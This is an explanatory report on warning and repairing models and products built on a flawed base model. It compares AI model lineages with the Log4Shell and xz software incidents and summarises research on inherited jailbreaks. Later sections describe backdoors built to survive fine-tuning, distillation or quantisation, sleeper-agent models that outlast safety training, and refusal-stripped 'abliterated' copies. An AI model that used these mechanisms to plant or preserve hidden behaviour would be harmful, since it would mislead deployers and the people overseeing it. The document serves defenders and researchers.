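# When a base model is found to be flawed: warning and repairing the models and products built on it

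## How one model's flaw becomes a flaw in many products

Many AI products run on a model that the product's maker did not train. Training a large model from scratch costs more than most firms can afford, so they start from a *base model*, a trained model that others adapt or build products on. Some firms use the base model unchanged. Others first make a *derivative*, a new model produced from the base model by further training or by an operation that takes less computation. One base model can have thousands of derivatives and be used in an uncounted number of products.

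When someone finds a defect in a base model, the models and products built on it may have the same defect, and the people who run them may not know about the dependence. Software has had this problem for decades, most famously with Log4Shell, a 2021 security hole in a logging component that a vast number of programs contained.

In software security, a *vulnerability* is a weakness that an attacker can exploit to damage a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) considered this term too narrow for models and proposed *flaw*, meaning any unexpected model behaviour outside the model's defined intent and scope. A hiring model that marks down applicants from one region has a flaw, even if no attacker is involved. Ordinary, expected mistakes are not flaws. Everyone expects a spam filter to miss some messages,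 so a report of one missed message is of little use, but a report of an easy way to get past the filter is worth acting on. The equivalent for a language model is a *jailbreak*, an input that makes the model do what its safety training should prevent.

### The routes from a model to a product

A model consists mainly of its *weights*, the numbers (often billions of them) that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. Most ways of getting a model into a product involve copying or altering its weights. *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (Wei, Kang and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the family of Qwen2.5-7B, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on Hugging Face, the largest public repository of models. Alibaba made Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by *fine-tuning* the base model, which means training it further on new data and so changing its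 weights. A user called bartowski then published a copy of the Instruct model after *quantisation*, which stores the weights at lower precision so that the model runs on smaller hardware. Nvidia's Eagle2.5-8B has several parents, including the same Instruct model and an image model from Google. The paper classes it as a *merge*, a combination of the weights of several models.

An *adapter* is a small trainable module that a developer attaches to a base model whose own weights stay frozen. The publisher usually distributes only the module, which the user loads on top of the base model, so the original weights still run unchanged in the finished system. *Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of another. The new model need not share any weights with the original, and training it requires only the original's outputs, so a model may have been distilled into others even if nobody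 outside its developer can download it.

Some products send each request over a network to a model on someone else's server and pass the answer back, so they contain no copy of the model.

Suppose a software firm takes the quantised Qwen copy, adds an adapter for insurance letters and sells the result as a claims assistant. The firm is a *downstream provider*, a company that supplies AI systems built on someone else's model. The insurer that buys the assistant is a *deployer*, an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work. The insurer's clerks see the assistant's brand name, and its technicians may see whatever name the software firm gave its model. Qwen2.5-7B has become a *transitive dependency*, a component that the product contains only because another component contains it. The contract may well make no mention of it.

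The name of a base model can be lost as people build on it and share the results on Hugging Face. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, analysed 1.86 million models on the site and compared derivatives with their parents. A parent's model card, the document that describes a model's uses and risks, was on average about twice as long as its child's, and about 30% of derivatives had cards with wording that marks automatic generation. The licence also changed in about 15% of parent-child links, mostly towards looser terms. Google's Gemma licence requires anyone who passes on a derivative to pass on the agreement too, yet when a child of a Gemma model changes licence, it most often moves to Apache or MIT terms, which have no such clause. A derivative that drops its parent's licence loses one of the few documents that would have named its base model.

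Products are even harder to link to the models they use. Hugging Face hosts more than a million Spaces, which are public applications and demonstrations. According to *Beyond Visibility and Technical Reuse* (2026), only 57,414 of the platform's roughly 2.56 million models (2.24%) were linked to any Space, and most Spaces expose no structured link to a model. A commercial product running on a company's own servers may leave no trace on Hugging Face.

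### Who can change the running copy

For repair, the most important difference between routes is who can change the copy that is now running. A *hosted model* stays on the servers of its developer or a cloud firm, and customers reach it over a network. Its operator can put a filter in front of it, swap in a corrected version or close a customer's account, and every product that calls the model gets the change with its next request. This arrangement has drawbacks for outsiders. Cattell and colleagues point out that users cannot see which version is answering them, and that nobody can reproduce a problem once the operator has repaired it.

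*Open weights* are model parameters that a developer publishes for anyone to download, run and modify. Only the holder of a copy can change that copy. The developer can post a better version, but usually has no way to push it to existing copies as a phone maker pushes out an update. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* says that nobody can roll back a release of open weights, although halting downloads can still slow the spread.

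A developer may be able to change some copies of its model but not others. When an independent cloud firm serves an Alibaba model to its customers, the cloud firm can change that copy but Alibaba cannot, so those customers depend on the cloud firm to learn of a flaw and act on it.

Holders also change their copies. The UK AI Security Institute reports that a few minutes of training on dozens of examples is enough to undo current methods of tamper-resistant fine-tuning. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that a search for "abliterated" on Hugging Face returns more than 8,000 models. The label usually means that someone has removed a model's refusals, so users have little need for a jailbreak. In October 2026 the trending list on Hugging Face's *Models* page included DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017, a Chinese open-weight model, and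 several copies by other publishers, two of them labelled "abliterated" or "uncensored". Another copy, which was quantised, had about 1.38 million downloads, against 117,000 for the original, so a warning on DeepSeek's own page would have missed most of those downloads.

### How much reuse there is

The counter on the same page showed 3,192,960 models, only some of which name a parent. Wei and colleagues collected the records of all 2,556,240 models on the platform on 3 February 2026 and found a valid derivation link for 750,495, or about 29%. After cleaning, their network held 270,177 adapters, 243,502 fine-tuned models, 124,908 quantised models and 14,455 merges, with a little overlap between the groups. Most models in the network have few or no descendants, but a small minority have a great many.

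A family can also span many generations. Laufer and colleagues found that Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM, had 146 derivatives across five generations. Eighteen were made directly from IBM's model, thirteen by quantisation and five by fine-tuning. Only two of the eighteen, both fine-tuned, had descendants of their own, and the other 128 derivatives all descend from those two. If IBM had warned only the publishers of the eighteen, it would have relied on two of them to pass the warning on to the rest. Some lineages on the platform are nearly 40 generations long. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) estimates that 7% of model downloads go to models at least two rounds of derivation away from their origin.

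The number of derivatives of a popular model family depends on who counts and by what rule. Rai (2026) reports in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* that Alibaba counts more than 300,000 for Qwen. Hugging Face's August 2026 report, quoted by Constellation Research, gives 151,448, with 180 to 210 new ones appearing each day through the first seven months of the year. Part of the gap may come from labels. In March, Hugging Face counted over 113,000 models with Qwen as their declared base and over 200,000 repositories tagged with its name, according to Diario TI's *Qwen supera 3.000 millones de descargas*. For someone who has to send out warnings, the count of declared derivatives is a minimum, because it leaves out copies whose uploaders did not record the parent and copies that were never put on the platform.

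Download figures do not measure how many products use a model. The 3 billion Qwen downloads in Rai's headline cover six months, and Hugging Face calculates such totals by counting requests for certain files. Diario TI explains that one person or automated build can make many requests. A request also does not prove that a product is in service.

### Four kinds of flaw

People use "flaw" loosely for four things that can go wrong with a model, and the response differs for each.

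The most common kind of flaw is behaviour in the model's weights, such as vulnerability to a jailbreak or a tendency to give unsafe answers. Developers can't fix this by correcting a single line of code. They can train the model further, put a filter around it or narrow its permitted use, and these remedies work to varying degrees. Cattell and colleagues contrast this with ordinary software, where the steps of a repair are usually clear and a program is either exploited or not.

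A *backdoor* is behaviour that someone has hidden in a model or program and that appears only when a particular trigger is present. A model with a backdoor will pass ordinary tests, and only the attacker knows whether it has a second trigger. The safe course is therefore to stop using the model, return to a copy from before the tampering and find out how the attacker got in.

Training data can be tainted by unlawful images, private records, or text that someone corrupted on purpose. The response has to cover every model trained on that data, because some may not be derived from the model in which the problem was found. Laufer and colleagues, for example, treat two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen1.5 as separate families because each is available as a base model. If both were trained on the same tainted dataset, no declared link would show it.

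The last kind of flaw is a bug in the code that loads or runs the model, rather than a problem with the model's behaviour. Ordinary software security processes already handle such bugs. Cattell and colleagues, for example, cite entries for PyTorch and TensorFlow, two widely used machine-learning libraries, in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Updating the library protects all models that run on it, whichever base model they came from, and leaves their weights unchanged.

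One incident can involve two kinds of flaw. An attacker who slips poisoned text into a dataset may be planting a backdoor, and investigators then need to trace the dataset as well as replace the model.

### The order of work

In a hypothetical incident, a developer publishes the weights of a base model, and 3,000 models on a public repository are listed as its derivatives. An outside researcher then finds a jailbreak that gets the base model to answer requests it should refuse.

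Investigators first need to test whether derivatives inherited the jailbreak. Fine-tuning may have weakened it in some and left it intact in others, so testing only the base model is of little use to a derivative's owner. Investigators then need to find the derivatives. The 3,000 declared derivatives of the invented model are easy to find, and for the rest investigators can use a *provenance test*, a statistical test of whether one model descends from another.

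Once a flaw is found, somebody has to warn the people concerned. The custom in software is *coordinated disclosure*, which means telling those who can fix a flaw before telling the public, and agreeing on a publication date with them. This assumes that only a few people can fix the flaw and that they will reply. Mindgard, a security company, jailbroke Kimi 2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese firm Moonshot, and got it to give instructions for making weapons. Mindgard told Moonshot but had received no reply when CBS News reported the jailbreak.

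The developer can meanwhile fix the model or take it off the market. *Withdrawal* stops further supply, while *recall* also takes back or disables what customers already have. In the invented incident, the developer can withdraw its model in an afternoon by deleting a page, but it cannot recall the copies.

If no repair arrives, deployers have to contain the flaw with a *compensating control*, a safeguard around a flawed component that lowers the risk while the flaw remains, such as a filter on the model's answers. Containment often has to come before other steps. For example, an insurer that learns on Monday that its claims assistant is open to a jailbreak will want the filter that day, before anyone has finished counting the derivative models. If a backdoor is suspected, withdrawing the model likewise becomes the first step, because testing may not find the trigger.

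The last step is to check whether the response worked. The result can go into a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The operator of a hosted model can rerun the jailbreak against the one version in service, but each holder of the invented model would have to run that test on its own copy.

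## What Log4Shell and the xz backdoor teach about repairing a shared component

Software maintainers have publicly handled flaws in shared components from discovery to repair, and two cases are well documented. Log4Shell was an accidental bug that remained for eight years in a component used by thousands of other packages. The xz backdoor was deliberate, and a developer noticed it when Linux distributions had only begun to adopt the affected versions.

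### Log4Shell, December 2021

Log4j is a free library that Java programs use to keep logs, which are records of what a system has done. Volunteers maintain it under the Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit. In 2013 the project accepted a contributed feature that let Log4j fetch data through JNDI, a Java service for looking things up by name. If a log message contained a specially formatted address, Log4j would contact it, and an attacker's server there could send back code that ran on the victim's machine. Programs log much of what strangers send them, such as usernames and search terms, so an attacker could take over a server by typing one line into a form. The US vulnerability database scored the bug 10.0, the maximum severity.

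According to the *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) by the US government's Cyber Safety Review Board, an engineer at Alibaba's cloud business emailed Apache about the bug on 24 November 2021. Apache decided it was impractical to keep the bug secret until everyone was ready, because too many parties had to act. Its developers discussed the fix in public from 29 November and marked a trial release on 6 December. Three days later a Chinese security company posted a redacted screenshot of a working attack on WeChat, and Apache rushed out version 2.15.0 on 10 December. The Board thought it reasonable to suppose that someone had worked out the attack from the trial release, but could not verify this. If so, the fix revealed the flaw, which is a standing risk for projects that develop in the open.

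Alibaba reported the flaw to China's industry ministry on 13 December, 19 days after reporting it to Apache. Chinese rules require firms to report flaws in their own network products to the ministry within two days, and news outlets reported that the ministry had suspended a partnership with Alibaba over the delay. The Board could not confirm the reason, but it worried that such a penalty would discourage researchers from going to the maintainers first.

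Researchers were now reading Log4j's code closely, and after releasing 2.15.0, Apache had to issue three more versions before the end of the month. The dates below come from the Board and the severity scores from Apache Log4j's *Security* page.

| Fixed version (Java 8 and later) | Flaw catalogued | What an attacker could do | Severity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.15.0 | 10 December | Run code by getting text into a log | 10.0 |
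| 2.16.0 | 14 December | Run code or extract data in some set-ups that 2.15.0 had left open | 9.0 |
| 2.17.0 | 18 December | Crash the program | 5.9 |
| 2.17.1 | 28 December | Run code, but only with write access to the logging configuration | 6.6 |

The Apache Software Foundation's early notice, *Apache Log4j CVEs*, described the hole left in version 2.15.0 as a way to crash a program. Apache later found that the hole could let an attacker run code, so a team that had read the notice and put off the second update was in more danger than it knew. Users of the older Java 6 and 7 needed separate releases. The last of these had come out by 3 January 2022, according to *Log4Shell Help for Central Publishers* (2021), a notice that Sonatype kept updating. Sonatype operates Maven Central, the main public store of Java packages.

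Log4j users could not go back to an older supported version that lacked the faulty feature. Apache had added the feature to Log4j 2 in a test version, before the first general release in 2014. Version 1 did not have it, but Apache had stopped supporting that version in 2015.

### How deep the library sat

On 16 December, Google (2021) counted 35,863 packages on Maven Central, more than 8% of all packages there, with at least one version that depended on the affected code. The average security notice affects 2% of packages, and the median notice affects less than 0.1%. Google had counted users of two Log4j components because the official record listed both. The record's editors then clarified that only one of them, log4j-core, contained the flaw, and by 19 December Google had lowered its count to just over 17,000 packages, or about 4%. About half of the packages in the first count therefore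 had nothing to fix.

Only about 7,000 packages in the first count used Log4j directly. The rest depended on it through other packages. In more than 80% of affected packages, the library was more than one level down, most often five and sometimes as many as nine.

Depth matters because a Java package typically specifies one exact version of each component it uses. Suppose an application uses package A, which uses B, which uses C, which uses Log4j. When Apache publishes a fixed Log4j, C still specifies the old version until its maintainer issues a new release. B's maintainer then has to adopt the new C, and A's maintainer the new B. In npm, the package registry for JavaScript, maintainers commonly accept any version within a range, so the next build picks up the fix automatically. Google pointed out that this also lets in new problems.

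The application's owner does have a shortcut. Java's build tools use the version that a package asks for only if no other version appears earlier in the dependency chain, so an owner who knows that the application includes Log4j can override the versions underneath by naming a safe one at the top.

Within a week of Log4Shell's disclosure, 4,620 packages had a fixed version, about 13% of the affected packages in Google's first count. Google called this a huge effort but still expected full repair to take years, because only 48% of the packages hit by earlier critical flaws had ever published a fix.

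### What the response cost

Organisations that ran Java software also had to find Log4j in their own systems. Log4j's maintainers do not know who uses their work, and the Board noted that no "customer list" existed. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, opened a public list of vulnerable products on 13 December, and on 17 December it ordered civilian federal agencies to deal with the flaw within two weeks. One cabinet department reported spending 33,000 hours on its response.

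The Board spoke to groups representing organisations that already used software bills of materials, which list the components inside a program, and none reported having found vulnerable copies of Log4j with them. The lists should have made the search easy, but the Board blamed inconsistent descriptions, missing version numbers and a lack of automation.

Where a supplier had no update ready, security teams blocked outgoing connections from vulnerable servers, deleted the file that contained the faulty feature, filtered incoming traffic for attack strings or took machines off the network. According to the Board, these compensating controls helped for a while but left the underlying fault in place, and later guidance replaced some of them. Installing an update could also interrupt a working service. In January 2022 the Federal Trade Commission warned that it would pursue companies that failed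 to protect consumer data from the flaw. The Board had anecdotal reports that this warning prompted a good deal of repair work.

Five days after the disclosure, Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, was seeing 400 attempts a second to exploit the flaw. Yet by July 2022 the Board knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure through Log4j, and it found that attackers had exploited the flaw successfully less often than many experts had predicted. This is weak evidence that the response worked, because many organisations kept no record of Log4j attacks and no central body collected reports. The Board called Log4j an "endemic vulnerability" and expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for perhaps a decade or longer.

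### Four years of vulnerable downloads

Download records support the Board's forecast. ITPro's *Nearly half of all Log4j downloads remain critically vulnerable* reported that 43% of downloads were still of vulnerable versions after Log4j's first 10 million downloads following the disclosure. The share was 39% on 16 February 2022, according to Rapid7's *Log4Shell 2 Months Later* (2022), and one in four after a year, according to the trade site Cloud Wars. Sonatype's *Log4j exploit updates* put it above 10% nearly three years after the fix. Sonatype's *Exploring Unnecessary Risk* (2025) reported that 13% of nearly 300 million downloads in 2025 were vulnerable, or about 40 million copies with a flaw that Apache had fixed four years earlier.

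All of these figures come from the records of Maven Central. Sonatype, which runs it, also sells tools for finding and replacing vulnerable components, so it gains when the problem looks large. Its method is simple, though. According to Sonatype's *Unnecessary Risk*, its analysts classed each download as vulnerable or fixed. Like Hugging Face's totals, the count includes repeat downloads by automated builds. It also misses copies that people downloaded before December 2021 and still run, so it could overstate or understate the number of live systems exposed.

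Sonatype's *Log4j in 2025* (2025) reports that vulnerable versions make up 29% of Log4j downloads in India, 28% in China and 22% in Japan, but only 9% in the United States and 8% in Brazil and France. The same fixed versions are available to everyone, so the differences between countries probably reflect how teams build and update their software.

Sonatype blames habit more than ignorance of the fix. Developers set a version once and never revisit it, nobody is clearly responsible for indirect dependencies, and scanners produce long lists of warnings without showing which version to move to. Sonatype calls the remaining risk avoidable because about 95% of the vulnerable components that developers download already have a safer version. That understates the difficulty for a team whose Log4j sits five levels down in its dependencies, because the package that brings it in may still require the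 old version. The team has to find this out and then risk overriding the requirement.

### The xz backdoor, March 2024

xz is a set of compression tools found on most Linux systems, and liblzma is the library at its centre. Andres Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, told a public security mailing list on 29 March 2024 that someone had planted a backdoor in it. He had noticed that logins over SSH, the standard way to control a remote server, were using too much processing power on a development version of the Linux distribution Debian. A failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He traced the delay to liblzma and at first suspected Debian's own package, then found the same code in the releases from the xz project itself.

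Whoever planted the backdoor hid most of it in compressed files that looked like test data. The line that activated those files was only in the release archives, so someone reading the project's public source code would not have seen it. The code installed itself only in certain builds for Linux distributions, and it tried to detect some debugging tools. When it ran, it replaced part of the routine that checks a login key. Freund, who wrote that he was not a security researcher, found the backdoor because it was slow, and a faster one might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

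SSH server software does not normally use liblzma. Debian and several other distributions had modified their copies to report to systemd, the program that starts services on many Linux systems, and systemd's library loads liblzma. A list of the server's official dependencies would therefore not have included liblzma.

Coordinated disclosure normally starts with the maintainer, but Freund thought the person who had committed the code was probably involved, so he did not report the bug to the xz project. He wrote instead to Debian's security team and then to a list for Linux distributors.

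The repair for xz was to return to an earlier version. Only versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 contained the backdoor, and most of the distributions that had adopted them had done so only in pre-release versions. Earlier versions of xz did the same job, and few users had had time to depend on anything new. When a developer on the mailing list asked whether people who built their own copy should return to a release before 5.6.0, Anthony Liguori (2024) replied that he would not trust even the older archives on the project's website, because the attacker clearly had the signing key and could have altered them. The safest older copy was therefore one that somebody else had stored before the attack. Most users did not have to find one, because their distributions published updates. Linux Compatible, a news site, listed notices for Debian's testing version, Gentoo, Arch, Kali and Fedora.

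### The copies that stayed online

Sixteen months later, the backdoor was still available for download. A Docker image is a packaged copy of a program together with the operating-system files it needs, and people usually make one by adding to an existing image, much as developers build on a base model. In *Persistent Risk* (2025), the security firm Binarly reported more than 35 images on Docker Hub, the main public store, that still contained the backdoor. Twelve were Debian's own, and the others were built on those. In four of the 24 entries for images built on Debian's, the infected version was the latest in the repository.

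The true number is probably higher. Docker has no index of the images built from a given base image, and Docker Hub has nearly 12 million repositories, so Binarly manually compiled a list of those likely to use Debian. It stopped after one generation of descendants and did not check images based on Fedora or openSUSE, which had also distributed the backdoored versions.

Binarly asked Debian to remove its twelve images, but Debian left them up. According to Binarly, the maintainer argued that users should be running up-to-date images. Binarly agreed with that advice, but replied that a public image with a backdoor that an attacker might reach over a network is still a significant risk. It conceded that the practical danger was limited, because an attacker would need the secret key and network access to a container running SSH. Binarly, like Sonatype, sells scanning tools. Even so, advising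 users to stay up to date does little for people who don't know they built on one of these images. The images have dates in their names, so a project that specifies the one from 11 March 2024 will get that exact image for as long as it stays online. Deleting it would break those projects' builds, which would alert some owners to the problem for the first time.

### What made repair possible

Five things made these repairs possible: a version number, a list of dependencies, a definite test for the flaw, a patch that could be installed without other changes, and a channel to deliver it. Neither incident had all five working well, and many systems stayed vulnerable to Log4Shell long after the patch largely because dependency lists were poor and delivery channels were slow. All five are usually weaker for a base model.

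An owner who knows a component's version number can look up whether they are affected. In xz, only two releases were. The component's name must also be exact, and Google's first count was wrong because the name was slightly off. Models have names and sometimes version numbers too, but a derivative's record may omit its parent's. File fingerprints are less useful for tracing models than for tracing Docker images. An image built on Debian's normally keeps Debian's files as an unaltered layer, so investigators can search for that layer's fingerprint. Fine-tuning and quantisation change a model's weight files, and therefore their fingerprints. An adapter is easier to trace because it leaves the base model's files unchanged.

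Dependency lists were the weakest part of the Log4j response, but they have improved, and Apache has included a bill of materials with Log4j since version 2.22.0. Similar lists for models are even newer. The xz case shows that any such list can miss a dependency, because SSH depended on liblzma only in the copies that distributors had modified.

Tests for the xz backdoor appeared quickly. Freund attached a detection script to his first message, and within 24 hours Binarly released a free scanner that it says raises almost no false alarms. Both look for particular code, which is either there or not. Testing for a jailbreak is harder because a model may refuse a harmful request nine times and answer it the tenth. A derivative's owner who tries the published jailbreak once and gets a refusal has learned very little about whether the model is vulnerable.

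An updated Log4j was usually a replacement file, and the programs that called it needed little or no rewriting. Repairing a model with further training can change its answers on subjects unrelated to the flaw, so every product built on it has to be tested again. The owner of a Java application can also specify the repaired version of a component in the build file, even when the application uses that component only through other software. The owner of a model five generations from its base can't replace a flawed ancestor this way, because the ancestor's weights are no longer a separate part. They have to repeat the later training on the new base or repair their own model directly.

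How quickly each fix arrived depended on the channel for delivering updates. Linux distributions send updates to machines that are set up to receive them, and many of those machines would have lost the xz backdoor without their owners doing anything. Under Java's usual practice, each maintainer in the chain had to pass the Log4j fix on by hand. A dated Docker image has no update channel, and a downloaded copy of an open-weight model usually doesn't either. Of these, a hosted model has the best channel.

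A channel that delivers fixes quickly also delivers bad updates quickly. The Linux users most exposed to the xz backdoor were those who installed new versions soonest, and customers of a hosted model likewise get each change whether or not anyone has checked it. A downstream provider that relies on automatic updates needs a way to return to the previous version, so the operator of a hosted model must keep that version available.

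All five conditions depend on people having time to act on them. The Board found that the volunteers who ran Log4j in 2013 lacked the resources for a security review that could have caught the flaw. The 2021 emergency took staff away from other work, including work on other vulnerabilities, and contributed to burnout among the people doing the repairs. AI tools that search code for weaknesses make this shortage worse because they can add to the reports maintainers receive, and somebody still has to confirm each one, write a fix and get it to users.

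## Testing whether derivatives inherit the flaw

After someone reports a flaw in a base model, the developer has to decide whether to treat its derivatives as affected too. Two kinds of flaw don't require testing the derivatives' behaviour. If the bug is in the code that loads or runs a model, owners check version numbers. They should check the program they use themselves, because people often run a quantised copy with different software from the original. If the training data was tainted, any model fine-tuned from the tainted weights counts as affected, however well it behaves, because that data is part of its history.

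Derivatives need testing for jailbreaks and backdoors because fine-tuning, merging and quantisation can weaken a flaw or leave it unchanged, and in a few experiments they have activated it.

### Jailbreaks in fine-tuned and quantised copies

Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *One Leak Away*, ran the most direct test of inherited jailbreaks. They took eight released chat models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, including versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma. They fine-tuned each model separately on five public datasets covering general instructions, programming and school mathematics, which produced 40 derivatives. They then prepared jailbreak prompts for 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public test set, without access to the derivative they were attacking. Another language model judged whether each answer was harmful.

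The score is the share of the 100 prompts that worked on both the released model and the derivative. Prompts that failed on the released model lower the score, so the share of working jailbreaks that carried over to the derivative is at least as high as the score.

Averaged over the five derivatives of each model, the score ran from 62.6% for Llama 2 13B to 89.0% for DeepSeek 7B. The researchers designed their method to find prompts that carry over, so these figures probably overstate how often a jailbreak found by chance would do so. When they applied an older automated method to the released models, between 9.4% and 39.6% of the prompts it produced worked on the derivatives.

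They also checked how much of this was inherited. With the older method, prompts prepared on a derivative's own base model consistently worked better than prompts prepared on an unrelated one. This was usually true with the newer method too, but prompts prepared on Qwen 7B worked better against DeepSeek's derivatives than against Qwen's own. Many prompts from unrelated models worked more than 60% of the time. A derivative's weakness is therefore partly inherited and partly common to language models in general, so a jailbreak report can matter to people whose models are unrelated to the base model.

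*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) compares how similar two models are internally with how well jailbreaks transfer between them, across all 380 pairings of 20 open-weight models. Every very similar pair shared strong jailbreaks, as did some dissimilar pairs. A lightly fine-tuned derivative is usually very similar to its parent, so its owner should expect it to be vulnerable to the parent's jailbreaks until a test shows otherwise.

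Tan and colleagues then tested their prompts on derivatives they had made or altered in other ways. These derivatives all used the same general-instruction dataset, and each range covers the eight model families.

| How the researchers made or altered the derivative | Prompts that carried over |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, 16-bit weights | 62–83% |
| Adapter on frozen base weights | 66–85% |
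| Further training on human preferences | 54–76% |
| Quantised to 8 bits | 62–86% |
| Quantised to 4 bits | 57–82% |

Quantisation changed the rate by at most 6 points in either direction for any family. Training on human preferences, a common way to make a model safer, lowered it by 5 to 13 points. An owner who has only quantised a model or added an adapter has little reason to think the jailbreak no longer works. The evidence is limited, though, because the researchers made every derivative themselves, tested no merges, and used models that are several generations old.

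Six existing defences did little against the prompts, and the best of them still let through at least 47% on each of the four families tested. The researchers' own defence cut transfer from 67–89% to 18–31%. Before fine-tuning, the owner secretly rearranges and rescales the released model's parameters without changing any of its answers. Prompts prepared on the public copy are then less likely to work on the fine-tuned model. The researchers saw no noticeable loss on ordinary tasks.

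The defence is of limited use once a flaw is known. Owners who have already fine-tuned would have to start again. Until they fine-tune the rearranged model, it gives the same answers as the original, so it has the same jailbreaks. The researchers also assume that attackers have no copy of the finished weights to work on directly, which is false if the owner publishes them.

### Backdoors after fine-tuning, merging and quantisation

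Fine-tuning often fails to remove a backdoor. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models with hidden behaviour and then gave them standard safety training. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) recounts that some of the behaviour survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, and that adversarial training may have taught the models to recognise the trigger better. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes backdoors that kept activating at high rates after further fine-tuning on other datasets.

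An attacker can also design a backdoor to survive later training. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) presents one that ordinary fine-tuning tends to reinforce, even though the attacker acts only before release and doesn't know what the new owner will train on. Fine-tuning on several tasks in turn made the backdoor more persistent, especially with techniques that stop a model from forgetting earlier skills, because these also preserve the backdoor.

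Huang and colleagues measured how often later training removes a backdoor, in 115 experiments on Qwen3-8B working as an agent that can call tools such as email. Each time, they planted a malicious backdoor, then fine-tuned the model to respond to a new trigger, as a defender who did not know the original trigger might. This erased about 56% of the original backdoors, and the rest remained detectable in some form. In some of the surviving cases, the original trigger now set off the response trained for the new one. Training the model to ignore the new trigger then erased almost all the survivors. When the researchers planted up to four backdoors together, the initial fine-tuning erased only about 36%.

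These rates come from fine-tuning that a defender chose in order to remove a backdoor. A firm that fine-tunes a model to write insurance letters isn't trying to remove one, so it has no reason to expect the 56% rate.

A backdoor can also stay inactive until someone modifies the model. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) describes one designed to become active when a user merges the poisoned model with another. The poisoned copy of Llama 3.1 8B complied with none of the harmful test requests, with or without the trigger. After light fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, it complied with under 1%. After quantisation to 8 bits, it complied with 91.7% when the trigger was present and 72.5% when it was absent. Quantisation had evidently damaged the model's refusals in general, and the trigger added only about 19 points. This is one test on one model,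 and Tan and colleagues found nothing similar when they quantised unpoisoned models. Still, a clean result on a base model can't clear its quantised copies, so investigators have to test the file that the product runs.

### Flaws that pass through distillation

A distilled model that shares no weights with the original can inherit a flaw only through its training examples. If the original (the *teacher*) gives unsafe answers in those examples, the new model (the *student*) may learn to give them too. A developer can search for such answers and delete them.

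Deletion may not be enough. Cloud, Le and colleagues, in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, a 2025 preprint that *Nature* published in April 2026, found that a student can pick up a teacher's traits from examples that have nothing to do with them. They called this subliminal learning. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) sets out the test step by step, for Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma3-4B and Ministral-8B:

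1. Researchers instruct the teacher to love owls.
2. The teacher continues number sequences or chess games.
3. A filter throws out anything that refers to owls, openly or subtly.
4. The researchers fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model on what is left.
5. For comparison, they fine-tune another copy on sequences from a teacher that had no instruction.

If the first student likes owls more than the second, it must have picked up the preference from the numbers or chess moves. Cloud and colleagues found the same effect for harmful tendencies, but not when teacher and student came from different base models. A student from the same family as a flawed teacher therefore needs testing even if its training data looks harmless. These experiments tested general traits, and a weakness to one jailbreak may not pass to the student in the same way.

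Distillation should remove many backdoors by accident. The student learns from the teacher's answers to a set of prompts, and if no prompt contains the trigger, the teacher never shows the hidden behaviour. Attackers can design around this, and *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) demonstrates backdoors built to survive distillation. The poisoned teachers, made from Llama 2 and Llama 3, scored about as well as clean ones on standard benchmarks, so a developer choosing a teacher by those scores would have had no reason to avoid them.

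### Testing a sample of the derivatives

Testing all 3,000 declared derivatives in the invented incident would delay the warning, so the investigators test a random sample.

Before running anything, the investigators choose the test set, the model settings, the number of attempts at each request and the score that counts as a failure. The test set might have 100 harmful requests, each in a plain version and a version with the jailbreak. Thirty attempts are reasonable, since a jailbreak that works one time in ten would fail all thirty times in only about 4% of cases.

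The investigators use the plain requests to identify derivatives that have lost their refusals altogether, perhaps because someone removed them on purpose. Such a model will fail with or without the jailbreak, so the investigators count it separately.

Next they run the whole set on the base model as a reference. If the jailbreak doesn't work there, something is wrong with the set-up, and refusals from the derivatives won't be evidence that they lack the flaw. Running the set on an unrelated model as well helps show how much of the failure rate is common to language models in general, as in Tan and colleagues' comparison. Somebody should also read a selection of the answers, since an automated judge makes mistakes.

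The investigators then draw 60 derivatives at random from the full list, because results from only the most downloaded models or the easiest to run would describe only those models. If a sampled model won't load, they keep it in the results as an unknown, since replacing it with a more convenient one would bias the sample.

In the invented incident, 45 of the 60 models fail, or 75%. A different sample of 60 could have given a different figure, so the investigators also report a 95% interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true share in about 95 of every 100 such samples. Here it is about 63% to 84%, or roughly 1,900 to 2,500 of the 3,000 models.

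The sample result is enough to justify warning all 3,000 owners at once, but each owner still has to run the test set on their own copy to find out whether it fails. Because the sample estimates the share of models that fail, and a few derivatives may have most of the users, the developer should also test the most popular ones individually, outside the sample.

Smaller groups need larger samples than people expect. If the 60 included 15 quantised models and none of those failed, as many as 18% of all the quantised models could still be vulnerable. The developer would need to test more of them before reassuring their owners.

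The same caution applies if none of the 60 fails. If a share *p* of the derivatives is vulnerable, the chance of drawing 60 sound models in a row is about (1 − *p*)^60, which is 4.6% when *p* is 5%. So even with no failures, about 5% of the derivatives, or 150 models, could be vulnerable. This upper limit is roughly three divided by the sample size, so 300 clean results would lower it to 1%, or 30 models. If only one of the 3,000 were vulnerable, the investigators would have to test 2,850 to have a 95% chance of finding it. Although failures in a modest sample can justify warning everyone, a clean result can't rule out the need for a warning.

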